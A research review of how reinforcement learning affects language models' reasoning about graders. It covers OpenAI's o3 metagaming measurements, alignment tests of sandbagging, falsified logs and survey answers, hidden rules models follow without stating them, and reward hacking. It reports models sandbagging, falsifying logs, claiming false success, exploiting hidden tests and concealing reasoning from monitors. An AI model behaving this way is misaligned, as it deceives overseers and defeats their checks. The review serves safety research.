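Barzdukas and colleagues built a model with two known policies by finetuning Gemma 3 1B, a small open model, on multiple-choice questions labelled either A or B. In half the examples, the answer began "I am Alice", and was correct if the question was labelled A and a refusal if it was labelled B. In the other half, the answer began "I am Bob" and the pattern was reversed. The finetuned model chose each name about half the time. Reinforcement learning on A questions alone then raised the probability of Alice to nearly 1. Accuracy on A rose from 0.40 to 0.63, and accuracy on B fell from 0.40 to zero, although the underlying questions were the same. The final accuracy on A was close to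 that of the original Gemma model, which suggests that training mostly changed which policy the model used rather than its ability. This is good evidence that selection can work roughly as the first equation describes, though the researchers built the model to make such selection possible.

Training can also change both which method a model chooses and how well it carries it out. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) taught a model with 1.5 billion parameters to solve arithmetic puzzles by working either forwards or backwards, then applied reinforcement learning on harder puzzles. A model that knew both methods reached at least 95 per cent, while models that knew only one levelled off at about 50 or 60 per cent. Most of the gain came from choosing the better method and a smaller part from carrying it out more accurately. No new method appeared, but the model learned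 to use forward reasoning on one type of puzzle and backward reasoning on the other. A single probability p can't represent that difference between puzzle types, and a language model might similarly learn to think about graders only where doing so increases reward.

EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* found that, after supervised finetuning, a tendency to hack transferred from some coding problems to others much more readily in OpenAI's GPT-OSS models than in Qwen 3 models. Models can hack out of habit, without reasoning about reward, so this result doesn't measure how far such reasoning transfers. It does suggest that transfer of reasoning may vary between models, in which case a threshold estimated on one family would not hold for another.

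No experiment appears to have measured the skill gap, the learnabilities or the transfer between environments for reward-seeking reasoning. The probability p is easier to estimate, by counting written remarks about reward, but a rise in it, like the one researchers measured during the training of OpenAI's o3, could come from a real advantage, from transfer or from chance. Comparing the pass rates of attempts with and without such remarks wouldn't identify the cause, because a model may think about its grader more often when a problem is hard. An experimenter would have to add or suppress the reasoning on the same problems and measure how the scores change. Meinke proposes a similar experiment, with models finetuned to reason about reward more often and environments chosen so that the reasoning helps. Training on one environment at a time would test the basic equations, and training on many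 would test whether a rarer thought needs more environments.

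## What models write about graders as training proceeds

Counting a model's written remarks about graders at several points in a training run shows roughly how p, the probability of such reasoning in Meinke's equations, changes. Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya did this for OpenAI's reasoning model o3 in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), covering part of the reinforcement learning that taught it to solve difficult tasks. OpenAI had not yet given o3 any safety or alignment training, so that training can't explain a rise during this period.

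They counted what they call metagaming, which is when a model reasons about feedback or oversight that lies outside the scenario in its prompt. The term comes from tabletop games, where a player metagames by using knowledge from outside the game to choose a move. Thinking about the grader doesn't count if the prompt describes the grader in full. Reasoning can count even if the model is wrong about what the grader rewards, or hasn't decided whether it is in training, a test or ordinary use. A model that follows an instruction only because a monitor might catch it disobeying is metagaming, even if it believes it is talking to a real customer. Speculating about what hidden tests will check also counts, so the category includes some honest work.

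### Five tests and an automated judge

The most detailed results come from five tests of whether a model behaves well under temptation:

- In the survey test, the model privately answers a survey that will decide what powers it gets in a later deployment. It must then give a copy to a safety board, which will refuse the upgrades if the answers look too power-seeking. The model misbehaves if it changes its answers in the copy.
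- In the sandbagging test, the model answers knowledge questions after learning that a high score will have a bad consequence for it, such as not being deployed. It misbehaves if it deliberately answers badly.
- The coding test sets a software task that nobody could complete, and the model misbehaves if it claims success.
- In the log test, the model has strong instructions to pursue a goal and then records a value above the permitted limit. It misbehaves if it falsifies the log.
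- The last test is a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which the model can deceive the other player to raise its own score.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya chose these five for technical reasons and see no principled reason to average over them in particular. An automated monitor read the chains of thought, using one general definition of metagaming and more specific criteria for each test. They also had to read many traces themselves, because the model's vocabulary changed. The words "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" were rare early in training but became more common, and they increasingly referred to something outside the scenario that was observing or scoring the model. The model also wrote "Redwood" more often than "OpenAI", apparently as a loose term for anything to do with evaluation, deception or alignment. A simple search for "grader" or "reward" would have missed a growing share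 of the remarks.

### What rose

The share of alignment tests in which the model wrote that someone might be testing its alignment rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent. This stretch of training included no alignment tests, so the tendency must have carried over from other tasks. Meinke's scaling argument depends on this kind of transfer, although the figures don't show whether reasoning about graders transfers better than ordinary skill does. The rate of such remarks stayed at zero on tests of engineering ability, so the model had evidently not picked up a phrase that it repeated everywhere.

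Metagaming in the wider sense rose on both the alignment tests and the engineering tests. Schoen and Nitishinskaya report that it also rose in more recent training runs at OpenAI and in an experiment that gave extra capabilities training to models that had already had safety training. They haven't studied the experiment in depth.

The model seems to have changed more in what it tends to think about than in what it knows. Its ability to tell real sessions from tests, which researchers measured afterwards, did not improve significantly over the same period. So p, from the previous section, rose without a clear improvement in at least one skill that reasoning about graders might use.

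In the log test, metagaming rose steadily while the amount of reasoning stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the rise didn't happen just because the model wrote more and so mentioned everything more often.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya ran the sandbagging test in two versions, both of which told the model it was being evaluated. In the standard version, a score *above* a threshold blocked deployment, and in the reversed version, a score *below* it did. They tried many definitions of evaluation awareness and found a significant rise over training only in the standard version.

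If the word "evaluation" triggered the remarks automatically, they should have become more common in both versions. Answering well conflicts with being deployed only in the standard version; in the reversed version, it also gets the model deployed. The reasoning therefore seems to grow where the model has something to work out. However, training could also have strengthened a habit of writing about the test whenever incentives conflict, without making the answer depend on what the model writes.

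According to one of the study's authors, the model wrote almost nothing about oversight when a user had explicitly permitted an action that would otherwise look risky. In one set of about a hundred such tasks, it wrote about oversight only when asked for a convincing phishing email for a training course, where it could not easily determine whether it should help. The same author says that on more ordinary work, such as fixing bugs in a codebase, the model often wrote at length about what the grader might check.

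The model also began to act on these ideas. Explicit reasoning about reward increased across the tests, and the model increasingly searched its environment for a grader it assumed was there. These searches are stronger evidence than the written reasoning alone that its references to a grader were literal.

### What did not follow

In the survey test, the model had come to consider more kinds of oversight and a wider range of ideas about what the test rewarded by the end of this training, but its behavior mostly didn't change. The rate at which it falsified its answers started high, then went up and down with no significant net change.

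The remarks may have had no influence on the answers, or they may have influenced them in opposite directions. In one trace, the model reasoned that it could lie because nobody could check its answers, then worried that a hidden evaluation might compare the two copies. If some traces end on the first thought and others on the second, the average can stay the same even though the reasoning determines each answer.

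Successful reward hacking in the training environments also remained very low over this period, as far as the researchers could observe. Talk of graders therefore probably grew alongside legitimate solutions rather than rewarded cheating, either because anticipating the checks helped or because, as in the GRPO example, training reinforces everything in a successful attempt.

Other researchers have found that training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour can give it a broadly malicious character, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Schoen and Nitishinskaya looked for this in the traces and ran some of the standard tests for it, but found no instances.

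### From the late checkpoint to the released model

They then compared the last checkpoint they studied with the released o3. The differences reflect everything OpenAI did to the model in between, including safety training.

| Test | Metagaming, late checkpoint | Metagaming, released o3 | Misaligned actions, late checkpoint | Misaligned actions, released o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding task | 62.1% | 58.3% | not given | not given |
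| Sandbagging | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |
| Log falsification | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |

On the coding task, later training barely reduced reasoning about the grader. Schoen and Nitishinskaya suggest that a model that already consults its idea of the grader can get through alignment training by adjusting that idea slightly, which may be easier than learning to act from the intended motives. This would be what Cushman and Morris called a habit of goals, since the model would keep trying to satisfy the grader and change only its view of how to do so.

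Sandbagging and reasoning about oversight both became more common. The researchers call this a rare case. The released model seemed to be acting at least partly on the consequences for its deployment or abilities, and it kept sandbagging under many different changes to the test.

In the log test, the model kept honest logs and showed almost no metagaming. It may have learned to keep its logs honest for good reasons, or it may still work out what an overseer would want but no longer write this down. Training could stop the model from writing about overseers even if no grader ever read its chain of thought, because in the late checkpoint such reasoning usually came with a falsified log. Penalising falsified logs therefore makes the reasoning less likely too, but it might remove the reasoning itself or only its written form. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say they are still working on a way to distinguish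 these possibilities. The second is plausible, since other researchers have found signs of unwritten grader awareness inside Claude models.

This reasoning is much rarer in ordinary use. Automated flagging followed by manual review confirmed metagaming in about 0.01 per cent of a sample of OpenAI's internal coding conversations and about 0.03 per cent of the model's turns in a sample of ChatGPT traffic. The two rates can't be compared because the samples involve different models and units. Still, these low rates suggest that rates above 50 per cent are specific to tests designed around a conflict and are a poor guide to how often a typical user would encounter this reasoning.

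### Four readings of a remark about reward

Suppose a model writes "to get higher reward, I should do X". In his 2025 follow-up, Turner lists four things this could reflect:

- loose language, in which "reward" is shorthand for doing well
- imitation of pretraining text in which AI systems reason about reward
- a plan to use reward as a means to some other goal
- a desire for reward as an end.

The o3 traces give some support to both readings. In one survey trace, the model wrote that it wanted to choose answers that would "maximize final reward" and that it cared only about the grade for this conversation. Taken literally, this describes reward as an end in itself. But the model used "reward", "grade" and "score" more or less interchangeably, as people do when they mean doing well.

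Loose language explains the log test less well, because people who use "full marks" as a figure of speech don't usually speculate about how the marking works. In that test, the model wrote about whether a language model would judge how believable its answer was, or whether the scoring looked for certain keywords.

Imitation explains where the model could have got such thoughts, but to explain why they became more common during reinforcement learning, we also have to assume that training strengthened them. This combination is quite plausible, and it is compatible with either of the last two readings, because a model that begins by imitating a character who plans for reward may end up doing the planning itself. A model could write exactly the same sentence whether passing is its final goal or a means of being deployed.

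A trace can show that the model described a grader before answering and that this description was available to everything it wrote afterwards, but not that the answer depended on it. Some written reasoning serves no purpose, and some is false. In the log test, for example, the model sometimes claimed to remember losing marks for being honest on a similar task. It almost certainly made this up, since it has no memory of earlier episodes and this stretch of training contained no alignment tests. Even an invented memory could have guided its choice, however.

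Showing that a model's remarks about a test affect its behaviour requires an intervention. Earlier work by Schoen and colleagues found that remarks about alignment tests influenced how often the released o3 misbehaved. The evidence is less clear for the late checkpoint. When it sandbagged, it sometimes argued that a typical model would score highly, so a deliberately low score would demonstrate its cunning. According to one of the metagaming study's authors, experiments that changed the test did not make clear whether this argument explained the behaviour. The same author warns that the traces are so rambling that they fit several incompatible explanations of the model's behaviour.

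How often a model writes about graders is also an unreliable guide to what it chooses to do. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark and colleagues compared checkpoints from the o3 training run with GPT-5.5, a separate and later model. GPT-5.5 metagamed no more than the late o3 checkpoint, but in some prompts it knowingly went against the stated grader much more often.

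### Whether a prompt has an outside

One objection to the concept of metagaming is that a prompt does not show where its scenario ends. A language model receives only text, and any capable reader of a text infers who might have written it and why. One person may expect the model to consider how its answer will be graded, since that is part of knowing what a good answer is. Another may think the model should not consider grading. Both could write the same prompt, and a model that tries to work out which person it is dealing with is already reasoning about something outside the scenario.

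In one published trace, the researchers showed the late checkpoint a benchmark question and asked whether the text was "part of a process by which developers oversee your behavior". The model tried to recall which dataset the question came from and what its writers would have counted as correct. A conscientious person might well do the same if asked something so vague. Because the researchers' question is itself about oversight, it is hard to say what an answer free of metagaming would look like.

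In reply, one author agreed that the concept is loose and needs a better definition, but pointed to clearer cases. For example, a model taking an ordinary test of ability sometimes decides not to cheat because it thinks something may be monitoring its actions, although the task mentions no monitor. The author had published the confusing trace to show how tangled the reasoning can get, not as an example of bad behaviour. The study describes metagaming as broadly useful and not inherently harmful.

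Because of this objection, the metagaming rate can't be treated as a rate of misconduct. The objection also weakens comparisons between tests, because the judge has to decide where each scenario ends. It does not undermine the finding that the rate rose over training, because the prompts and their writers' intentions stayed the same from one checkpoint to the next.

Narrowing the concept to whether the model thinks it is being tested might not help. Schoen and Nitishinskaya adjusted the model's internal activity along directions meant to separate tests from real use, with mixed results. In some cases, pushing in either direction removed the misaligned actions. They concluded that the difference between a test and real use isn't the one that matters for this model.

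### Newer models

The available figures for later models come from different tests and judges, so they can't be used to extend the o3 curve. According to Forkast, a trade news outlet, OpenAI found more written metagaming in GPT-5.6 Sol than in GPT-5.5. Sol's successor, Astra, was released in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a slight rise in metagaming during training that varies between datasets. Astra metagames more than GPT-5.6 Sol on some tests and less on others.

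More exact figures are available for a narrower behaviour, awareness of being evaluated. OpenAI had each model produce the next turn in tens of thousands of its employees' past coding tasks, with simulated tool responses. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of an evaluation in 9.6 per cent of cases and GPT-5.6 Sol's in 2.8 per cent. GPT-6 Sol's rate was 4.76 per cent in a later comparison on a slightly different set of tasks. Apollo Research found much higher rates in tests designed to provoke deception and sabotage, with 41.1 per cent for Astra and 27.7 per cent for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning effort. Astra's rate at maximum effort was 50.6 per cent.

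As with o3, the amount of metagaming depends heavily on the kind of task. OpenAI found far more of it on a set of extremely hard hacking problems than in the simulated coding work. Astra's remarks on the hacking problems were mostly about whether someone had made the task impossible on purpose. *SCARCE* (2026) gives examples from GLM-5.3, a non-OpenAI model, which wrote about graders in a negotiation exercise when it had zero seconds left and so could not make a valid bid.

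While working on a coding benchmark, GLM-5.3 also reasoned that the hidden tests probably came from the real project's own fix. It then found that fix in the local version history and applied it word for word. The model appears to have predicted how the grader worked and then exploited it, but we can't tell from one trace how common this pattern is, or whether the model would have copied the fix anyway.

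Written remarks may also be becoming a less reliable sign of whether a model is considering its grader. OpenAI tested whether its models could control their chains of thought when told to, such as by alternating upper and lower case or by thinking about something other than the question. Among traces of similar length, GPT-5.5 succeeded 1.7 per cent of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1 per cent and Astra 60.9 per cent. Astra's control increased during reinforcement learning, although OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on the chain of thought. Astra is also less likely than its predecessor to write down incriminating information about its own misbehaviour. A low rate of written metagaming in a model like Astra is therefore weaker evidence that it isn't considering its grader than it would have been in o3.

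## Training experiments on what is learned with and without being said

A model that rarely writes about its grader may have learned nothing about it, or may have learned something it doesn't write down. These two cases are hard to tell apart in a large training run because nobody has a complete list of what the graders rewarded. In a small experiment, researchers can choose a rule, reward a model for following it, and see whether the model's reasoning mentions the rule.

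### Loan decisions based on nationality

In *Do models say what they learn?*, Arditi, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, an open chat model, to act as a loan officer. Each prompt described someone applying for a $5,000 loan, with a random age, gender, education, occupation, nationality, income and expenses. The researchers asked the model to judge whether the applicant would repay the loan, and to write out its reasoning before approving or rejecting the application. But the grader counted approval as correct for every Canadian and rejection as correct for every American. It gave 2 points for a correct decision and up to 1 more for the right format, and did not score the content of the reasoning.

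The model learned the rule within about 150 steps of GRPO and then followed it on about 99.5 per cent of 2,000 new applications. It never gave nationality as a reason. The word "Canadian" or "American" appeared in 43.9 per cent of its responses, usually in a summary of the applicant's details, compared with 42.8 per cent before training. The results were essentially the same when the rule favoured Americans instead.

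The reasoning changed with the applicant's nationality, but someone reading only one application would not notice. One 65-year-old administrator's expenses exceeded his income by $1,090. When the prompt described him as Canadian, the model called this a minor concern and approved the loan. When the researchers changed only his nationality, the model wrote that he might struggle to repay and rejected the application.

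Arditi and colleagues tested whether the reasoning affected the decision. They took 1,200 responses whose reasoning did not mention nationality, switched the nationality in the prompt, kept the reasoning fixed and asked for a new decision. About 85 per cent of the decisions stayed the same, so the slant of the reasoning usually outweighed the applicant's nationality.

Gwern objected that the model may have decided before writing anything, and then used its excuses as a record of that decision. The excuses always agreed with the nationality during training, so training gave the model no incentive to check one against the other. At his suggestion, the researchers repeated the test but let the model continue reasoning before it decided, and the share of unchanged decisions fell to 75 per cent. Arditi also had the trained model answer without reasoning, and its accuracy fell only slightly. The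 reasoning could therefore determine the decision when it conflicted with the nationality, but the model didn't need reasoning to follow the rule.

### How training can preserve reasoning that does no work

Some researchers call text like this vestigial reasoning, by analogy with organs that a species keeps after they lose their use. The model doesn't need the text to earn reward, but training reinforced it because it accompanied reward.

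Suppose early in training the model writes eight responses to a Canadian's application. Four approve it after remarks about a stable job, and four reject it after remarks about a tight budget. None gives nationality as a reason. The approvals score higher, so the update makes everything in them more likely, including the remarks about the job. The next applicant is an American with similar finances. This time the rejections score higher, so the update makes the remarks about a tight budget more likely.

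The applicants' finances are unrelated to the correct answer, so over many applications the updates that tie remarks to finances mostly cancel, while the updates that tie remarks to nationality accumulate. The model learns to write encouraging remarks about Canadians and discouraging ones about Americans, and also to decide directly from nationality.

Training would equally have reinforced "approve, because the applicant is Canadian", but a chat model almost never writes that. Suppose it does so once in 10,000 attempts and then always approves, while it approves Canadians in half of its other attempts. The gradient of the success rate is about 0.0001 × 0.5, or 0.00005, with respect to the log-odds of the remark, and 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25, with respect to the log-odds of approving without it. The second gradient is 5,000 times as large, so silent approval improves first, as local skill does in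 Meinke's race. Once the model silently approves 99.5 per cent of Canadians, the remark can raise the success rate by at most half a percentage point.

The model keeps making remarks about jobs and budgets because writing more doesn't lower its reward. A length penalty would probably remove some of these remarks, but it might also lead the model to compress its writing in ways that are hard to read.

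If this account is right, training should make a model cite an attribute in its reasoning more often only if citing it already tended to accompany correct decisions. Arditi and colleagues found this pattern when they based the rule on gender, age, education, occupation or net income. Citing the attribute became modestly more common where it had correlated with correct decisions before training, and modestly rarer where the correlation had been negative.

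One rule approved people whose expenses exceeded their income. The model often discussed net income, but it described small surpluses as dangerous and small deficits as negligible. The language model that judged the responses counted this as openly using net income, because it evaluated each response separately and couldn't detect the inconsistency between them. Such a judge may therefore overestimate how often a model discloses the rule it follows.

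Earlier training that discouraged open discrimination might partly explain the silence about nationality. The rules were also simple enough to follow without writing out any steps. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that models often reveal a hack in their reasoning when it requires several steps and a lot of exploration, but often carry out direct hacks without mentioning them.

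### Planted cues and wrong answers

In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic trained models on questions where a hint in the prompt pointed to a wrong answer and the grader rewarded that answer. The models learned to exploit the hints but seldom mentioned them. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026), which reviews this work, reports that models often disclosed a hint in fewer than 20 per cent of cases, and that rewarding outcomes improved disclosure at first, but the gains soon levelled off. The training had not penalised the models for writing about the hacks, so they had not learned to hide the hacks from a monitor.

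*Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Turpin, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) used the same design with Llama 3.1 8B, another small open model, and multiple-choice questions. The seven cues included a sentence saying that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer and code that marked a certain letter as correct. In 90 per cent of the training questions, a cue pointed to a wrong answer and the grader rewarded that answer. The other questions had no cue, and the grader rewarded the right answer.

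A model may choose the cued answer by mistake rather than because of the cue. To control for this, Turpin and colleagues asked each question twice, with the cue pointing to a different answer each time, and counted the model as influenced only if its answer changed to match the cue. They then checked whether the model cited the cue in its reasoning as a basis for its answer.

The researchers also varied how the model behaved before reinforcement learning. One copy had no preparation, another was first trained on reasoning that ignored cues, and a third on reasoning that acknowledged their influence. The figures below are averages over five cues that appeared in the reinforcement learning but not in this preparation.

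| Preparation | Admits the cue's influence, before | Admits it, after | Follows the cue, after | Follows it silently, share of all responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 11% | at least 99% | 88% |
| Trained to ignore cues | 4% | 1% | at least 99% | 99% |
| Trained to admit influence | 43% | 94% | at least 99% | 6% |

The three copies received the same rewards and ended up following the cues equally often, but they disclosed doing so at rates ranging from 1 to 94 per cent. What a model writes about a rule can therefore depend more on what it tended to write before reinforcement learning than on whether it learned the rule. This matters when comparing how often different models mention graders, because their developers may have prepared them differently for reinforcement learning.

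The 94 per cent figure is limited evidence of honesty. By the end of training, the copy trained to admit influence blamed a cue almost every time. The cues also influenced it every time, so the researchers could not check whether it would still blame a cue that made no difference. At earlier checkpoints, its admissions distinguished influenced answers from others with a balanced accuracy of up to 77 per cent, where guessing would give 50. They were informative, but far from a complete account of the model's decisions.

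### Whether rewarding the answer makes the reasoning matter

Both experiments use rules that a network can follow without writing anything. On harder tasks, training might make a model rely more on its reasoning, since good reasoning should produce more correct answers. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, using 40 kinds of puzzle and Qwen2.5-3B, a model that had been trained to follow instructions but not yet trained with reinforcement learning to reason.

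They cut the reasoning short at each point and forced the model to answer. Let pₖ be the probability of its original answer after the first k of its T reasoning tokens, and let p_T be the probability after all of them. They define the causal importance of reasoning as

CIR = (1/T) Σₖ JS(pₖ, p_T)

where JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Here each distribution has two outcomes, the original answer and anything else. If the model is as confident in its answer at the start of the reasoning as at the end, the score is zero. If the answer becomes likely only near the end, the score is high.

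Rewarding correct answers lowered the score on 19 of the 40 tasks, and the score finished below 0.1 on 18. Accuracy could improve without such reliance on the reasoning. When the task was to transform a grid of numbers, for example, the model got better at producing the final grid while its reasoning shrank to a vague plan.

A control supports the view that this reasoning contributed little to the model's answers. Yu and colleagues trained another copy of the model to answer immediately, with everything else unchanged. On tasks where the trained model's reasoning had little causal importance and was too vague for another model to work out the answer from it, the copy that answered immediately did about 5 percentage points better on average. On the remaining tasks, reasoning improved accuracy by 18 points. The control matters because cutting off a model's reasoning partway puts it in a situation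 it never met in training, whereas the second copy was trained from the start to answer without reasoning.

The starting point mattered here too, as the tasks where reasoning was important before training tended to be the ones where it was important afterwards. For eight tasks with scores near zero, the researchers first trained the model on 64 examples of written reasoning from OpenAI's o3-mini, without the final answers. After the usual reinforcement learning, causal importance reached about 0.4, compared with about 0.05 without the examples. So outcome rewards can strengthen useful reasoning once the model produces it often enough, but they don't reliably create it.

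A low score shows only that the model can do the task without its reasoning. The loan model would probably score near zero because it could decide from the nationality alone, yet most of its decisions followed the reasoning when the reasoning and the nationality conflicted. Similarly, a remark about a grader could be unnecessary on most tasks but still change the answer on the few where it points to a different answer than the model would otherwise give.

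Results from models that already reason at length are mixed. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) trained two small reasoning models for 800 steps and measured how well a monitor model could tell from the reasoning whether a hint had influenced the answer. Their score is the share of influenced answers the monitor caught multiplied by the share of uninfluenced answers it cleared. Most of the improvement came in the first 300 steps. With training on mathematics alone, the score rose by 0.11 in those steps and then fell by 0.04, which resembles the plateau in Anthropic's experiments.

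Checkpoints with better scores tended to pay more attention to the prompt and less to their own reasoning when answering. This suggests that the reasoning had become more informative without having more influence on the answers. But attention weights are an uncertain guide to cause. Xiong and colleagues tested one of the two models more directly by giving it reasoning prepared in advance, some of it written by a larger model, with the conclusion altered. On most tasks, the model's answers followed the altered conclusion more often at the checkpoints with better scores, which suggests that the reasoning had gained influence.

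### Correct programs with thoughts about passing tests

Training can also reinforce thoughts about tests even when every answer it reinforces is correct. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems that included the test cases, one of which was wrong. A program could pass every test only by making an exception for the wrong one, which they counted as a hack.

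They first instructed the model to pass the tests even if that meant writing such an exception, and it hacked 28 per cent of the time. They sampled ten attempts at each problem to find honest ones, then used a language model and their own inspection to remove any remaining hacks, which left 146 honest solutions. They finetuned the model on these solutions, including the reasoning, but deleted the instruction about exceptions from the prompts. They call this re-contextualisation.

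On new problems of the same kind, the finetuned model hacked significantly more often than before. When the researchers left the instruction in the training prompts, finetuning on the same solutions made the model hack less. So the increase did not come from mistakes in the labels or simply from training on these programs.

The most likely cause is the reasoning that came with the programs. In half of the reasoning traces the model mentioned a test case, in 32 per cent it said it intended to pass the tests, and in 20 per cent it said that a test was wrong. In one problem, the model had to write a function that returns the smallest of three numbers. It noticed that a test expected 20 where the right answer was 0, considered adding a special case, and then wrote the correct function. Finetuning on this example teaches the model to write a correct function, but also to consider special cases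 that nobody has suggested.

The second lesson can outweigh the first, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose the model thinks about passing the tests in 10 per cent of its attempts, and hacks 40 per cent of the time when it does and 2 per cent when it doesn't. Its overall hack rate is 5.8 per cent. Now suppose finetuning raises the frequency of the thought to 32 per cent, as in the training data, and cuts the hack rate after the thought to 30 per cent. The model now hacks less often after thinking about the tests, but its overall hack rate has risen to 11 per cent because the thought is now more common. If the model had started out thinking about the tests in 90 per cent of its attempts, finetuning it to the same end point would have lowered its overall hack rate from 36 to 11 per cent.

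Training on GPT-4o-mini's solutions with the instruction deleted made GPT-4o hack more, but it made GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked often, hack less. In every model, deleting the instruction led to more hacking than keeping it. Because the effect appeared across different models, it is unlikely to have come entirely from subliminal learning, in which a model passes on a trait through data that seems unrelated to it. Subliminal learning usually requires both models to share an origin.

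The resulting model hacked nearly as much as one given ordinary training on only hacks. One reader pointed out that this comparison is a little misleading, because the ordinary training kept the instruction in the prompts and so partly taught the model to hack when told to. Other readers wanted a version trained on the programs alone, to show whether the effect requires the reasoning, and Azarbal agreed that this would be valuable.

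No other group appears to have published a replication, and the original evidence comes from one set of coding problems and a multiple-choice version of it. Later work by Azarbal reverses the method by generating responses with prompts that discourage misbehaviour and then training on them with more permissive prompts.

Turner, who mentored the project, sees the result as support for his view that reward reinforces the computations that led to it. A reader of the study pointed out that training on written reasoning makes the model more likely to write it again, but need not strengthen the hidden computation that first produced it. In this experiment, training probably strengthened a different computation, because the model first wrote about exceptions while following an instruction and then had to learn to write the same words without one.

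The method was also supervised finetuning, not reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning the prompt stays the same, so thoughts about tests would have to become common for some other reason, as thoughts about graders did while OpenAI was training o3. Azarbal and colleagues say their mechanism is almost certainly not why leading models hack today. But their result shows that a developer can't rule out an increase in hacking just by ensuring that no hack is rewarded.

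A higher hack rate doesn't show that the finetuned model plans for reward either. The model may have learned that a special exception usually follows text about passing tests, and write the exception without predicting a score. If it were planning, it should stop writing exceptions when told that the grader ignores the visible tests, even if it still writes about passing them.

### Rules that nobody wrote down

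Model-free shaping predicts that a network won't write down the rule it follows if it can earn reward without doing so. But the loan model could have learned either "approve Canadians" or "the grader wants Canadians approved, so approve them". Both rules produce the same decisions without a written explanation, and nothing in the training favored one over the other. The first, simpler rule seems more likely in a task with a single unchanging grader, although the experiment didn't test this.

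One result from Turpin and colleagues is harder to explain as a separate habit for each cue. They repeated the reinforcement learning on the model that had received no special preparation, but left three of the seven cues out of training. After training, the model followed those three cues 69 per cent of the time. Before training, the average for these and two other cues was about 10 per cent. The model had therefore learned something more general than a response to particular words or symbols, but it admitted the influence of the new cues in only a small minority of cases.

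One of the three was the code that marked a certain letter as correct, which is a simple description of a grader. A model that represented what the grader would accept, without saying so, could use this code the first time it saw it. So could a model that had no idea of a grader and had learned to choose whichever answer the prompt singles out. To distinguish the two, an experimenter would have to leave the cue where it is and change what the model believes the grader rewards. Moving the cue to another letter wouldn't work, because both models would follow it.

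## Experiments that set the grader's preference against other aims

The easiest way to change a model's estimate of what its grader prefers is to state the grader's preference in the prompt, alongside an instruction that conflicts with it.

### Graders described in the prompt

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* lists a test in which the user asks for an odd or an even number and a block of metadata describes a grader that rewards the opposite. The user never refers to the metadata, so a model whose only aim was to help would have little reason to act on it. The o3 checkpoint that answered 4 when a user wanted an odd number was taking a version of this test.

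Bronson Schoen's version, in *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, began with a puzzle about the same o3 training run. The model would often correctly identify a scenario as a test of its alignment, reason at length, and misbehave anyway. Schoen and his colleagues had assumed that it was trying to work out whether the scenario was real or a test, but most of its reasoning seemed to be about how the answer would be graded. They therefore wanted a task that had only an instruction and a hint about reward, with no story that could be real or fake, so that they could change the wording one piece at a time. The gaming rate is the share of responses in which the model follows the hint by giving an odd number.

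The late checkpoint gamed the task more often than both the early one and the released o3, which OpenAI had since put through safety training. This order held when Schoen reworded the instructions, although the wording greatly affected how often each one gamed the task.

Over training, the model increasingly followed hints in fields labelled "score" or "grade", but it did not follow hints labelled "cost" or "loss", as it should have if it were just copying a conspicuous answer. It also did not follow hints labelled "evaluation", which is harder to explain. A learned association with words like "reward" might explain why it treated "score" and "cost" differently, but would not easily explain the result of another variant, in which Schoen wrote the hint in Brainfuck, an almost unreadable programming language. The late checkpoint decoded that hint entirely by reasoning and then followed it.

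Discouraging the model from following the hint had little effect. It still did so when told that this would be misaligned, and even emphatic statements that nobody wanted this behaviour left the late checkpoint's gaming rate above zero. Schoen also added a line saying what percentage of responses an auditor would check for compliance with the user's instructions. The percentage affected the model's behaviour somewhat, but the model still followed the hint when it was almost certain to be caught. When the prompt promised that a human would read its reasoning after any violation, the model often decided that this was a bluff, reasoning that nobody could review such a large dataset.

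That last response shows why such tests are hard to interpret. An experimenter can't assume the model believes what the prompt says about grading, such as "an odd number means shutdown." OpenAI reports that by the end of this training, the reasoning could be so elaborate that researchers struggled to tell whether the model thought it was in training.

A model that recognises the test may also choose the well-behaved answer to get reward. In one transcript from Højmark and colleagues, a model reasons that it should side with users because graders will reward that. In another, a model treats the grader's stated preference as a trap and sides with OpenAI's leadership. GPT-5.5 likewise took a conflict between grader and user to be a test, and wrote its code in the user's preferred style. These examples are hand-picked, but in tests like these generally, a model that cares about the user will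 give the same answer as one that wants to impress the researcher behind the test. GPT-5.5's defiance of graders' stated preferences is therefore poor evidence that it seeks reward less than o3 did.

Prompt-based tests still give some idea of how far a model's written reasoning and actions diverge. In tests that Højmark and colleagues built to detect reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints wrote about the grader in 30 to 32 per cent of transcripts and took a final action aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 per cent. At least 7 per cent of transcripts must therefore contain such an action without any written reasoning about a grader, and counting remarks would miss them.

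### Changing the belief outside the prompt

Højmark and colleagues avoid the prompt by training the belief into the model's weights. They use synthetic document finetuning, in which a model continues its training on invented articles and memos that take a false claim for granted. The procedure has four steps:

1. The researchers write a description of a world in which, for example, OpenAI's code grader gives higher scores to list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in Python.
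2. A language model breaks the description into separate facts.
3. The same language model expands these facts into about 4,600 documents, such as news articles, academic papers, internal memos and question-and-answer threads.
4. The model under study trains on the documents by predicting the next token, as it did in pretraining.

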